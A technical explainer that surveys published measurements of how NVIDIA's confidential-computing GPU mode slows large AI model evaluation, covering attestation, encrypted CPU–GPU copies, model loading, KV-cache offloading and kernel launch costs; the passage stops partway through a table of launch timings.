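# Performance of confidential GPU computing when evaluating very large AI models

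## What a confidential GPU protects and how its cost is measured

Confidential computing uses hardware features to hide data from a computer's operator while the computer is working on it. Ordinary encryption protects data stored on a disk or crossing a network, but a processor needs readable data to compute, and whoever runs the machine can normally read that data from memory. Most large AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs). NVIDIA has offered a confidential-computing (CC) mode since its Hopper generation of GPUs, which extends this protection from the CPU, the machine's main processor, to the GPU.

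Confidential GPUs can be used for outside testing of AI models. The model's owner holds the weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, and loses control of the model if anyone copies them. The evaluator holds test prompts, which stop being a fair test once the owner has seen them and can train on them. Neither wants to reveal its secret to the other or to the cloud company whose machine runs the test. With a confidential GPU, the two sides first agree on the software that will load the model, run the prompts and report the scores. The machine starts that software in a sealed environment and produces a signed hardware report of what is running. After each side checks the report, the evaluator sends the prompts and the owner releases the weights. In the version that NVIDIA describes, the model stays encrypted until the check succeeds, and a key service then sends the decryption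 key into protected memory. The hardware keeps the cloud company out of the sealed environment, but the software has to keep the two parties' secrets from each other, so both need to inspect it beforehand.

In published measurements, running a model on a confidential GPU reduces its throughput by anywhere from under 1% to more than half, depending on the software, the number of GPUs and the number of requests in progress.

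### The protected machine

A confidential GPU always works with a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that can share a physical server with others. In a confidential one, the CPU uses Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP to encrypt the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host never holds. The host is the physical server and the software its operator controls. The operator assigns one or more whole GPUs to the virtual machine and sets them to CC mode, which puts a firewall around each GPU's memory and control registers. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) tested the firewall on an H100, a Hopper GPU, with about 4.2 million reads covering the whole range of registers that the host can address. With CC mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned values. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, and 1,042 addresses still returned a value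 whose meaning NVIDIA has not documented.

The owner of a secret checks an attestation, a report signed by the hardware, before sending the secret to the machine. Each GPU carries a private key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip during manufacture, and the report's signature traces back to that key. A verifier checks the chain of certificates, asks an online NVIDIA service whether they are all still valid, and compares hashes of the GPU's firmware and settings with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. The CPU supplies a corresponding report for the virtual machine. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that programs can run on the GPU only after this check succeeds. The check typically happens once, at start-up, and adds no delay to individual requests, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*.

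### One prompt from arrival to answer

Following a single prompt is the easiest way to see where CC mode adds time. Suppose the model's weights are already in GPU memory. The prompt reaches the server over the network under ordinary web encryption, because the network card is outside the protected area. Software in the confidential virtual machine decrypts the prompt and splits it into tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The tokens then travel from the CPU to the GPU over PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its add-on devices. Commands travel the same way. The GPU does nothing until the CPU sends it a kernel launch, a command to run one function. A single pass through a model can involve hundreds to thousands of these launches, according to *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026).

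The GPU now carries out prefill, the phase in which it reads the whole prompt at once. If the model is too large for one GPU, its weights are split across several, which exchange partial results over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct link between GPUs. Prefill ends when the GPU produces the first token of the answer. The GPU sends this token back over PCIe so that the software on the CPU can record it and prepare the next step.

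Decode follows and produces one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. Every step repeats the circuit: a little control data and one or more launch commands go in, the GPUs exchange partial results, and a token comes out. Little data has to move, because the GPU keeps its intermediate results for earlier tokens, the KV cache, in its own memory. Verma and Drean put the amount at a few kilobytes per token. But the crossings are frequent. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes one prefill and 999 decode steps, so a delay of one millisecond per step adds about a second.

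CC mode encrypts what leaves a chip along this path:

- The CPU encrypts the confidential virtual machine's memory, which sits in separate memory chips.
- The CPU and GPU encrypt the data and commands that they send each other over PCIe, which pass through a bounce buffer, a shared staging area in the host's memory.
- On Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, the GPUs also encrypt their NVLink traffic.

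The protection has small gaps. When Gu and colleagues dumped the staging memory, they found that the driver had encrypted the contents of its commands to the GPU's control processor but not the message headers or queue positions. An operator can therefore see that commands are being sent, and some of their order, but not what they contain.

GPU memory holds the weights and prompts unencrypted, and the firewall blocks the host from reading them. The memory sits in the same package as the processor, and the threat model excludes attackers who open that package and probe inside it. Leaving the memory unencrypted matters a great deal for speed, because the GPU doesn't have to encrypt or decrypt data as it moves between memory and the arithmetic units.

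How far protection extends across multiple GPUs depends on the GPU generation. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the Hopper and Blackwell modes. NVIDIA advertises a single security domain across a whole rack for Rubin, the newest generation, and VentureBeat reports that encryption covers the rack's entire NVLink network.

| GPU generation | Largest protected group | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
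| Hopper (H100, H200) | Eight GPUs, a whole server for one tenant ("Protected PCIe") | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Up to eight GPUs | Encrypted |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Encrypted |

### Who made the measurements

Most of the figures for large models come from three 2026 works, all by companies with a business in confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested a server with eight B200 GPUs for the company Confidential.ai in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (the B200 study). Yin and Wang (2026), of Phala, wrote *The Serialized Bridge* (the B300 study). Phala sells confidential GPU computing and advertises "up to 99% efficiency" for the older H100 and H200. Supermicro, which builds the servers, lent the hardware for the study. Verma and Drean tested eight B300s and eight H200s for Tinfoil, which serves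 AI models from inside protected machines. NVIDIA, which sells the GPUs, has published its own B300 benchmark.

Few studies are free of such ties. Spanish and European public grants supported *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), but its experiments used a single H100 and focused on swapping models in and out of the GPU's memory.

All the sellers gain if customers believe that the protection slows computation only a little, so the low figures need the most scrutiny, especially because they come from setups that the authors tuned themselves. The high figures, performance losses of a quarter to a half with untuned software, are less suspect, although a firm that knows how to do the tuning has some reason to emphasize them.

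### Computation inside the GPU

The clearest evidence that CC mode barely slows arithmetic comes from Yin and Wang's tests on a B300. They multiplied matrices of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers, the kind of operation that makes up most of a language model's computation. The GPU ran at 1,573.70 trillion operations per second with CC mode off and 1,569.81 trillion with it on, or 0.998 times normal speed. They then chained 96,000 matrix multiplications into one CUDA graph, a recorded sequence that the GPU replays on a single command. The chain took 7,029.49 milliseconds with CC mode off and 7,037.80 with it on, 1.0012 times as long. The CPU played no part between multiplications, so this test could only reveal a slowdown inside the GPU, and there was practically none.

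In Yin and Wang's memory test, access to a one-gibibyte block of GPU memory slowed by about 9%, from 3,156 to 2,879 gigabytes per second. They call the drop modest and still describe GPU memory as being at parity, without giving a cause. A loss of that size, if real, would matter for decode with few requests in progress, which spends most of its time fetching weights from memory.

Results from whole models make a loss of that size unlikely. Asad and Grunseid served Qwen2.5-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, on one B200 with software adapted to CC mode. With 1 to 32 simultaneous requests, throughput stayed between 0.2% above normal and 0.6% below it. If memory were 9% slower, throughput should have fallen further, at least with few simultaneous requests. The B300 figure comes from a single run and may partly reflect how the test started and timed its work.

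Asad and Grunseid also checked memory capacity and power draw. On a B200, the driver reserves a fixed 700 megabytes of the roughly 183 gigabytes of memory in CC mode. CC mode did not increase power draw. Where it lowered throughput, it usually lowered power draw too, because the GPU spent more time waiting for the CPU or other GPUs.

### Paired comparisons and percentages

A sound measurement of the slowdown from confidential computing compares the same machine with protection on and off. Asad and Grunseid ran each test on the same GPUs, with the same system disk and model files, and changed only the GPU's CC setting and the type of virtual machine. Verma and Drean likewise kept the serving software, model, workload and number of GPUs fixed. In both studies, "off" means an ordinary virtual machine, and "on" means that the GPU's CC mode and the CPU's memory encryption are both enabled. The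 difference is therefore their combined slowdown, not each processor's share. Moving a model to a confidential virtual machine from hardware where it runs without any virtual machine might cause a further slowdown that these comparisons leave out. They also leave out start-up and attestation, which Asad and Grunseid did not time.

The usual measure of performance is throughput, the number of tokens per second that a server produces across all the requests it is handling. The number of those requests is the concurrency. A single user notices two delays. The time to first token is mostly prefill, and the time per output token, also called inter-token latency, is the average interval between later tokens. For an evaluation that runs thousands of prompts, throughput matters most because it determines how many GPU-hours the job takes.

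Papers report the overhead as either extra time or lost throughput. If each step takes a fraction *x* longer, throughput falls by a fraction *x*/(1 + *x*), so the difference between the two percentages widens as the overhead grows.

| Extra time per step | Throughput kept | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 2% |
| 10% | 91% | 9% |
| 30% | 77% | 23% |
| 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 118% | 46% | 54% |

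The last row is Verma and Drean's worst case, in which the very large model Kimi K2.6 runs across eight B300s and processes one request at a time. A throughput loss *L* multiplies the GPU time for a fixed amount of work by 1/(1 − *L*), so with a 54% loss the same work takes about 2.2 times as many GPU-hours.

The conversion is exact only if decode takes up all the time. For one request at a time on this setup, Verma and Drean report that CC mode retains 46% of throughput in one table and 52% in another. They do not explain the difference, but the higher figure may include prefill, which CC mode slows less than decode.

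Mixed conventions are a more common source of confusion. Asad and Grunseid mostly report throughput losses, but they give the effect on vLLM, a widely used serving program, as about 50% in a test where throughput fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. That is a 33% loss of throughput, or 50% more time per token. For its B300 benchmark at 128 concurrent requests, NVIDIA lists the effect of turning CC mode on as -7.5% for throughput and -8.1% for time per output token. Time per token should rise when service slows, so the second minus sign presumably marks a worsening.

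### Traps in the measurements

Programs run on a GPU in CC mode can distort later measurements, because they sometimes leave the GPU in a state where it reports 100% utilisation and draws more power but produces fewer tokens. One early, uncontrolled run in the B200 study showed a 16% loss for this reason, on a workload whose true loss was 2%. Asad and Grunseid regard this as a testing artefact and took all their published figures from a freshly booted machine.

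CC mode also makes CUDA event timers, which GPU programmers normally use to time their code, unusable. The timers can return negative durations because NVIDIA restricts fine-grained timing that could help an attacker infer what the GPU is doing. This can also hurt performance, since serving software often times several versions of a function to find the fastest and may keep a slow one if the timers are wrong. NVIDIA's workaround is to read a different clock on the GPU, and Asad and Grunseid used that clock or plain elapsed time.

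CC mode also disables the performance counters that profiling tools read. NVIDIA provides a developer mode that restores the counters and keeps encryption on. Asad and Grunseid needed a debug mode to time individual commands. Because that mode slowed the machine, they used those runs to find where the time went and measured throughput in other runs.

Results also vary from run to run. Asad and Grunseid estimate this noise at about two percentage points either way for a single run, and their own results support the estimate. They tested MiniMax-M2.7, a model of 229 billion parameters, on eight B200s with prompts of 1,024 tokens, answers of 2,048 and 32 requests at a time. One pass gave a loss of 4.8% and another, with the same settings, 1.1%. Two sessions of five repeats per mode gave median losses of 3.6% and 2.8%. With one request at a time, the confidential machine was 2.4% faster in a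 single pass. Most of the figures from Verma and Drean and from Yin and Wang also come from single runs. Yin and Wang, who had to return their B300 server, say they interpret no headline difference smaller than 13%. Single runs are enough to tell a 10% loss from a 50% loss, but not to rank two setups that lose 2% and 3%.

CC mode disables some features that make an ordinary server fast, so a benchmark that also turns them off in the non-confidential baseline understates the slowdown. On Blackwell, for example, CC mode disables multicast, which lets the switch chips between GPUs do some of the addition when GPUs combine their results. NVIDIA ran its B300 baseline without symmetric memory, an option in the serving software SGLang that can speed up such exchanges. If that option would have made the baseline faster, NVIDIA's reported throughput losses of 1.0% to 7.5% are too low.

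Yin and Wang's data show how much the choice of baseline can change the measured loss. They served a 27-billion-parameter model on one B300 with vLLM, which by default overlaps the end of one decode step with the start of the next. This overlap doesn't improve throughput in CC mode. With it turned off on both machines, the ordinary one produced 4,153 tokens per second and the confidential one 4,104, a loss of about 1%. With the overlap on, the ordinary machine reached 4,522, and the confidential machine's 4,104 is 9% lower. Both comparisons are accurate, but a customer who would otherwise run vLLM at its default settings loses 9%.

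## Copying data and model weights to the GPU

CC mode hardly slows computation on the GPU, but it slows every transfer between the CPU and the GPU. A program that copies data in the usual way moves about 55 gigabytes per second (GB/s) with CC mode off and 10 to 12 GB/s with it on. Generating text moves so little data that the lower bandwidth barely affects it. The lower bandwidth matters when a machine loads a model, swaps one model for another, or keeps part of a model's data in CPU memory because it doesn't fit on the GPU.

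### The path of one copy

Without CC mode, a program asks CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, to copy a block of data. A copy engine, a unit on the GPU that only moves data, then reads the block directly from the CPU's memory, which is called direct memory access (DMA). The CPU can do other work in the meantime. *PipeLLM* (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that on an H100 with CC mode off, the copy request returned in 1 to 2 microseconds whether the block held 32 bytes or 32 megabytes.

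In CC mode the copy engine cannot read the confidential virtual machine's private memory, because the CPU blocks all devices from it. A copy from the CPU to the GPU therefore takes a longer route:

1. CUDA detects that CC mode is on, and a CPU core reads the data from private memory and encrypts it with a cipher called AES-GCM.
2. The core writes the encrypted data into the bounce buffer.
3. A copy engine fetches the encrypted data over PCIe by DMA.
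4. The copy engine decrypts the data, checks that nobody has altered it, and writes it into the GPU's protected memory.

To copy data from the GPU to the CPU, the copy engine encrypts the data and places it in the bounce buffer, and a CPU core then decrypts it into private memory.

AES-GCM encrypts the data and attaches an authentication tag, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the message. Each encryption needs an initialization vector (IV), a number that the sender has never used with the same key. The CPU and the GPU agree on a starting IV and each add one after every message, so they don't have to transmit the IVs. As Nertney and Mandakolathur explain, this numbering also protects against an attacker who records an encrypted message and resends it, because the receiver has already moved on to the next IV. However, it also means the receiver can only decrypt messages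 in the order the sender numbered them.

CUDA cuts large copies into pieces. Asad and Grunseid counted 17,505 CPU decryption calls while a B200 sent 8.25 gibibytes to the CPU. Each call handled about 517 kilobytes, which matches the size of the driver's bounce buffers. They also found that these buffers belong to NVIDIA's driver. SWIOTLB, the Linux kernel's bounce buffer, carried only disk and network traffic on the B200 machine, although Verma and Drean had given it as an example of the staging area. Enlarging SWIOTLB should therefore not speed up copies to the GPU.

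### Bandwidth with CC mode off and on

The table shows sustained rates for large copies by a program with one CUDA context (the workspace CUDA sets up for a program on a GPU).

| GPU | Direction | CC off (GB/s) | CC on (GB/s) | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | CPU to GPU | 55.3 | 5.8 | Tan and colleagues |
| H200 | CPU to GPU | 55.3 | 10.0 | Yin and Wang |
| H200 | GPU to CPU | 55.1 | 10.4 | Yin and Wang |
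| B200 | CPU to GPU | 51.6 | 10.2 | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300 | CPU to GPU | 55.5 | 11.3 | Yin and Wang |
| B300 | GPU to CPU | 57.4 | 12.1 | Yin and Wang |

The B300 computes much faster than the H200 but copies only slightly faster in CC mode, because the CPU's encryption speed limits both. Asad and Grunseid found that one core of their server's processor can encrypt at most about 13.9 GB/s with AES-GCM. Copies reached about 72% of that speed, and on the largest copies the core spent 77% of the time encrypting. The H100 copied only about half as fast as the other two GPUs, possibly because its server had an older processor and older software.

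The B200 row relies on a paper that gives two conflicting speeds for copies from CPU to GPU with CC mode on. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s in their tests of copy size and thread count, but elsewhere they report 3.5 GB/s, against 51.6 GB/s with CC mode off, and describe copies as 15 to 19 times slower. They do not reconcile the figures. The 51.6 GB/s baseline in the table goes with the 3.5 GB/s result.

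Other measurements vary similarly. On an RTX Pro 6000, a Blackwell GPU without NVLink, Yin and Wang measured about 5 GB/s in one single-context test and about 11.5 GB/s in another. Verma and Drean give a range of 4 to 11 GB/s for one kind of copy on a B300. *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing in GPU-based Systems* (Yang, Sonji and Jog, 2025), which comes from the University of Virginia rather than a seller of confidential computing, found copies up to 19.7 times slower and an encryption rate of 3.36 GB/s. Large, well-arranged copies can therefore realistically reach 10 GB/s per GPU, but an untuned program may get a third of that.

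### Streams, threads and contexts

Programmers normally speed up copies by splitting them across CUDA streams, which are queues of work that the GPU can process in parallel. In CC mode, extra streams barely speed up copies. Yin and Wang sent 32-byte copies from a B300 to the CPU, first through one stream and then through sixteen. The extra streams cut the average time per copy from 17 to 13 microseconds with CC mode off, but only from 40 to 39 microseconds with it on. An H200 showed the same pattern, with 35 microseconds for one stream and 34 for sixteen.

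Using more CPU threads does not speed up copying and can slow it down. On the B200, Asad and Grunseid measured 10.2 GB/s from CPU to GPU with either one or four threads, 7.8 GB/s with eight, and 5.4 GB/s with sixteen. Copies from GPU to CPU stayed between 9.8 and 10.9 GB/s across these thread counts. They attribute this to NVIDIA's software, which runs the encrypted session with each GPU on a single thread.

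Using more contexts raises the total copy rate. A program normally has one context per GPU, but it can create more, and separate programs each have their own. Yin and Wang raised the total rate on the RTX Pro 6000 from about 5 GB/s with one context to about 35 GB/s with 24. On the B300, several processes together reached 34.2 GB/s to the GPU and 40.0 GB/s from it, or 62% and 70% of the normal rates. One core cannot encrypt that fast, so several cores must have been encrypting for the same GPU at once. Asad and Grunseid say that encryption scales only across GPUs, but they tested a single context, so this seems to hold only for that case.

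The numbering of messages helps explain the difference. Gu and colleagues found that an H100 has eight logical copy engines, which programs reach through secure channels. Each channel keeps its own IV counters, so messages have a fixed order within a channel but are independent across channels. Yin and Wang infer from copy times that all the streams in a context share a small, fixed pool of these channels, though they could not observe the channels directly. Their inference has some support from NVIDIA's operations guide, according to which the supply of secure copy channels limits how many contexts a GPU can have in CC mode.

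Spreading the data over several GPUs should also help, because each GPU has its own session, keys and copy engines. None of these studies reports the combined rate when several GPUs load data at once.

Yin and Wang also tested whether encryption speed limits the rate by turning off the CPU's special instructions for AES-GCM encryption. Turning off the basic ones (AES-NI and PCLMULQDQ) cut combined two-way bandwidth from 40.4 to 5.5 GB/s, which confirms that the CPU encrypts the data on its way to the GPU. Turning off only the newer, wider versions cut bandwidth by just 3.4%. That drop should have been much larger if encryption speed had set the limit. Yin and Wang conclude that the secure channels and the set-up work for each copy limit the rate.

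That conclusion probably applies only to programs with several contexts. One context carried at most about 23 GB/s, both directions combined, so the 40.4 GB/s test must have used more than one. With a single context, encryption occupies a core three quarters of the time, so a faster cipher would still help.

### Why pinned memory becomes the slow route

An operating system can move a program's ordinary memory around or write it out to disk. Programmers call such memory pageable. The GPU cannot safely read it by DMA, because the data might move, so the driver first copies it into a buffer that stays put. To avoid this extra copy, programmers pin memory, which means asking the operating system to keep it at a fixed physical address. Pinning is standard advice for fast transfers, and Verma and Drean's measurements on a B300 show it backfiring in CC mode:

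| Memory, CPU to GPU | CC off | CC on | Bandwidth kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned | 55.7 GB/s | 4–11 GB/s | about 20% |
| Pageable | 19.2 GB/s | 15.0 GB/s | 78% |

Pinned memory loses its advantage because the GPU can no longer read the virtual machine's private memory, even at a fixed address. Data from both pinned and pageable memory now goes through encryption and the bounce buffer. Transfers from pageable memory slow down less because they already needed an extra copy.

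This explains why the two became equal, but not why pinned memory became slower. Verma and Drean guess that NVIDIA has not optimized pinned copies for CC mode, and they say that only NVIDIA could confirm it. Pinned copies also slowed down on their machine with Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, to about 18% of normal bandwidth. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential virtual machines on their server do not support pinned buffers for the GPU, so a program that requests them gains nothing.

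The problem is simple to fix once identified. Asad and Grunseid changed their serving software to stop requesting pinned memory. NVIDIA made a similar change to its serving software, TensorRT-LLM, which now uses pageable memory for some copies in CC mode.

### The fixed cost of a small copy

Every copy has a fixed cost that does not depend on its size, and a further cost for each byte. The time for a copy of *n* bytes is roughly

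*t* = *a* + *bn*,

where *a* is the fixed cost and *b* the cost per byte. Asad and Grunseid measured the rate for different copy sizes on a B200 in CC mode. Dividing each size by its rate gives the time per copy:

| Size of copy | Rate (GB/s) | Time per copy (microseconds, calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 KB | 0.13 | 32 |
| 64 KB | 1.86 | 35 |
| 256 KB | 4.93 | 53 |
| 1 MB | 7.21 | 145 |
| 16 MB | 9.41 | 1,780 |
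| 64 MB | 9.64 | 6,960 |

All six times are within 10% of a fixed 30 microseconds plus 0.1 nanoseconds per byte. The two parts are equal at about 300 KB, and bandwidth matters more for larger copies. For smaller copies, combining several into one saves nearly 30 microseconds for each copy eliminated.

Published figures for the fixed cost range from 3 to 330 microseconds, because they measure different things:

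- **3 to 6 microseconds** is Asad and Grunseid's figure for the time that a CPU core spends setting up the cipher for a small copy on the B200. It is one part of the 30 microseconds.
- **About 40 microseconds** is the time that Yin and Wang measured for an entire 32-byte copy from a B300 to the CPU. The same copy took 17 microseconds with CC mode off, so CC mode added about 23.
- **About 330 microseconds** is Yin and Wang's estimate of the set-up cost of a copy from CPU to GPU. They inferred it from timings inside the virtual machine and from a profile of vLLM, without tracing the driver or the copy engine.

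The 330-microsecond estimate cannot apply to every copy, because a complete 4 KB copy on the B200 takes about a tenth as long. In the vLLM profile, the copies for which vLLM allocated new pinned memory each time were far slower than the rest, averaging 1,389 microseconds with CC mode on and 31.7 with it off. The allocations may not explain the delay, because vLLM generated tokens no faster when Yin and Wang changed it to reuse the same memory. The 1,389 microseconds may include time spent waiting for other work to finish. For planning, 30 to 40 microseconds is a better estimate for a plain small copy.

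CC mode also makes the program wait longer for a copy request to return, because the CPU has to encrypt the data before the program can continue. In Tan and colleagues' H100 tests, a request to copy 32 bytes to the GPU took 15 microseconds to return, and a request to copy 32 megabytes took 5,252 microseconds. Such waits can delay token generation even when the copy is tiny.

### Loading a model's weights

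The largest copy in most evaluations happens at the start, when the machine loads the model. Yin and Wang timed this for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, whose weights fill 59 gibibytes in 15 files. They ran every version of the loading software with CC mode on:

| Loading method | B300 | RTX Pro 6000 |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM's default loader | 287.1 s | 287.4 s |
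| Same file format, eight threads | 56.8 s | 66.8 s |
| fastsafetensors, a faster published loader | 36.3 s | 36.8 s |
| Eight pooled contexts | 20.0 s | 20.5 s |
| Eight pooled contexts, created in advance | 8.4 s | 8.8 s |

The pooled loader divides the files among eight workers, each with its own CUDA context, so that several encrypted copies can run at once. It then assembles the pieces into complete tensors by copying them within the GPU, which needs no encryption. Creating eight secure contexts took 5.2 seconds, destroying them took 3.9, and allocating memory took 0.3, so reusing the contexts saves time. A version that created a new context for every file took 253.7 seconds, barely faster than the default. The fastest version creates the contexts before loading begins and removes them in the background afterwards.

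The 34-fold slowdown in model loading that Yin and Wang report compares a slow loader with a fast one, both in CC mode. They report no load time with CC mode off, so their data don't show how much of the 287 seconds confidential computing caused. Lower bandwidth in CC mode can account for only about 4.5 seconds, because the 63 GB of weights would take about 5.6 seconds to copy at the B300's single-context rate in CC mode and 1.1 seconds at its normal rate. The default loader moved only 0.22 GB/s and must have spent most of its time on something else, such as reading files or making many small copies. Even the fastest loader averaged 7.6 GB/s, less than one context can sustain in a plain copy test.

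The same rates give a rough idea of the load time for a much larger model. Consider a checkpoint, the stored files of a model's weights, of 1 terabyte (TB), which could hold a trillion parameters at one byte each. The times below are extrapolations, and they ignore the time to read the files from storage:

| Assumption | Total rate | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Default loader's rate on the B300 | 0.22 GB/s | 75 minutes |
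| Fastest pooled loader's rate on one B300 | 7.6 GB/s | 2.2 minutes |
| Eight GPUs at 3.5 GB/s each | 28 GB/s | 36 seconds |
| Eight GPUs at 10 GB/s each | 80 GB/s | 13 seconds |

The last two rows assume that eight GPUs can receive different parts of the model at full speed at once, which would keep at least eight CPU cores busy encrypting. They also assume that the data is already in the virtual machine's memory. Storage would probably be slower than the encrypted link, since one fast solid-state drive reads roughly 14 GB/s and would need over a minute to read 1 TB. In a confidential evaluation, the weights arrive encrypted under the owner's key, so the CPU has to decrypt them before encrypting them again for the GPU. Decrypting 1 TB would take a single core over a minute at 13.9 GB/s, but software can divide the work among many cores.

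An evaluator who loads a model once and tests it for a day can tolerate even the 75-minute load, which would take about 5% of the time. Frequent restarts would waste a lot of GPU time, because all eight GPUs sit idle while the model loads.

### Swapping models on one GPU

Slow copies reduce performance most when a server loads models repeatedly. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* describes experiments in which three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters shared one H100. The server kept only one model loaded at a time, although all three sets of weights, at 16 to 27 GB each, would have fitted together in the GPU's 80 GB. Requests for all three models arrived in irregular patterns over 20-minute runs, and the server batched requests for the same model to avoid constant swapping.

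With CC mode off, the server completed 45 to 70% more requests per second, which means that turning it on cost 31 to 41% of throughput. Requests also took longer, so fewer met their deadlines:

| Deadline | Met with CC off | Met with CC on |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 70% | 50% |
| 60 seconds | 85% | 70% |
| 80 seconds | over 90% | over 90% |

Loading models caused almost all of the loss. Once a model was loaded, it processed requests equally fast in both modes, and unloading took no more than 0.01 seconds in either. Even with CC mode off, the GPU spent less than half its time on inference because this workload swaps models so often. The 31 to 41% loss is therefore close to a worst case for small models on one GPU. An evaluation that alternates between the model under test and a second model that grades its answers could have the same problem, unless it keeps both in GPU memory or collects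 all the answers before grading them.

### Moving the KV cache out and back

The KV cache can also use up GPU memory, since it grows with the length and number of the texts being processed. Serving software can move parts of the cache to CPU memory and restore them later, so the GPU doesn't have to process the same text again. In CC mode, the CPU has to decrypt the cache when it arrives from the GPU and encrypt it before sending it back.

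Yin and Wang tested restoring cache from CPU memory on a B300 with Qwen2.5-3B, a small model. Each request needed 1.1 gibibytes of cache. CC mode raised the time to first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds, an increase of 131%. On the slower RTX Pro 6000, the increase was 43%.

Lower bandwidth explains only a small part of the B300 result. At the measured single-context rates, copying 1.1 gibibytes takes about 21 milliseconds with CC mode off and 105 with it on, a difference of 84 milliseconds, whereas CC mode added 530. Yin and Wang attribute the rest to congestion, in which the large restore copies and the small copies that vLLM makes at every decode step compete for the same secure channels. Their fix supports this explanation. When they turned off the vLLM setting that overlaps one decode step with the next, the time to first token fell to 413 milliseconds, within 2% of normal.

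Another fix is to move less data. By default, vLLM's offloading sent far more cache to the CPU than it restored. On the RTX Pro 6000, Yin and Wang configured it to save only blocks that had already appeared at least twice. This cut the outgoing data from 2.3 gibibytes to 2.3 megabytes and the time to first token in CC mode from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds. Avoiding the transfers altogether is better still, and Asad and Grunseid recommend keeping both the weights and the KV cache on the GPU.

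### PipeLLM and encryption ahead of time

In 2024, Tan and colleagues ran OPT-66B, a model with 132 GB of weights, on one H100 with 80 GB of memory. They used FlexGen, which keeps some layers in CPU memory and copies them to the GPU whenever the model needs them. Every pass through the model therefore sent many gigabytes through the encrypted link, and CC mode cut throughput by up to 88.2%. They also ran the smaller OPT-30B under vLLM. CC mode made little difference when there were few requests, but it cut performance by 33.3 to 52.8% once vLLM had to swap KV cache in and out of GPU memory.

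A server with eight B300s has about 2.3 TB of usable GPU memory, so a trillion-parameter model fits at one byte per parameter. Swapping on the scale of the H100 tests is now mostly a problem for people who run a model on too few GPUs.

PipeLLM, built by Tan and colleagues, reduces the delay from encryption by encrypting data while the GPU is computing. As the GPU works on one layer, PipeLLM predicts which data the GPU will request next and has the CPU encrypt it in advance. The prediction is fairly easy for language models because FlexGen loads layers in the same order on every pass, and vLLM usually restores the most recently removed cache first.

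PipeLLM has to encrypt each block with the IV that will be current when the GPU receives it, but the IV is a counter that advances with every message, including any small copies sent in between. PipeLLM therefore slightly overestimates the IV and sends one-byte dummy messages until the counter reaches that value. If the program requests blocks in a different order, PipeLLM can rearrange them within a batch. It also write-protects the original data to detect whether the program changes a block after encryption.

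PipeLLM reduced the throughput loss to less than 19.6% in the offloading tests and to between 5.2% and 14.2% in the OPT-30B cache-swapping tests. When Tan and colleagues made PipeLLM predict every sequence incorrectly, performance dropped by only 8.3%, because it could still use much of the encrypted data after sending some dummy messages.

Even when CPU encryption added no delay, copies to the H100 reached at most 40 GB/s, well below the normal rate. This is close to the best rate that Yin and Wang obtained with several processes on a B300, and it suggests there is another bottleneck besides CPU encryption. PipeLLM also lets the host work out when the model is swapping data, because the host can see the dummy messages.

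Encrypting the weights once and sending the same encrypted copy each time would be faster still, but it would let an observer recognize repeated data and an attacker replay old messages, both of which the changing IVs prevent. Tan and colleagues suggest that future GPUs could support safe reuse in hardware. Trusted I/O would let the GPU read private memory directly over an encrypted link, removing the need for both the bounce buffer and the guessing.

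## Launching work on the GPU and reading back tokens

While a model generates text, CC mode delays many of the small, frequent exchanges between the CPU and GPU, mainly kernel launches from the CPU and the readback, which copies each new token to the CPU. Serving software that handles these exchanges badly can lose a third or more of a single GPU's throughput in CC mode, while software adapted to CC mode usually loses 1 or 2%.

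### How a launch reaches the GPU

With CC mode off, the CPU writes its commands into a buffer in ordinary memory, adds the buffer's address to a queue, and writes to a register on the GPU to signal that work is waiting. The GPU then fetches the commands by DMA. The CPU doesn't wait for the GPU to finish, so it can queue many launches in advance.

In CC mode, the commands have to pass through the staging memory in encrypted form. Gu and colleagues traced how one of NVIDIA's drivers, which moves memory pages between the CPU and an H100, deals with this:

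1. The driver encrypts the commands and puts them in the staging memory.
2. The GPU runs a fixed command, loaded during set-up, that decrypts them into its protected memory.
3. The GPU runs the decrypted commands, and a companion channel moves the queue forward.
4. The GPU writes an encrypted completion signal to the staging memory, and the driver decrypts it.

They expect CUDA's kernel launches to have similar protection, but they could not trace them because NVIDIA keeps that part of its software closed.

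The reason for the slower launches is uncertain. Asad and Grunseid attribute the delay to encrypted messages to the GPU's control processor, citing Gu and colleagues. But Gu and colleagues found that this processor communicates only with the driver inside the operating system, whereas CUDA handles launches within the program. However, Asad and Grunseid saw calls to the control processor when they traced system calls on the B200, so newer hardware or drivers may work differently. Verma and Drean observed that most of the delay came from set-up before the encryption.

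### The price of one launch

Asad and Grunseid timed launches on a B200, and Verma and Drean timed them on a B300. All times are in microseconds:

| GPU | Operation | CC off | CC on | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | One launch | 3.45 | 15.7 | 12.3 |
| B200 | Synchronization alone | 1.62 | 1.67 | 0.05 |
| B300 | One launch in a continuous series | 7.4 | 26 | 18.6 |
| B300 | One launch, then waiting for its result | 14 | 55 | 41 |

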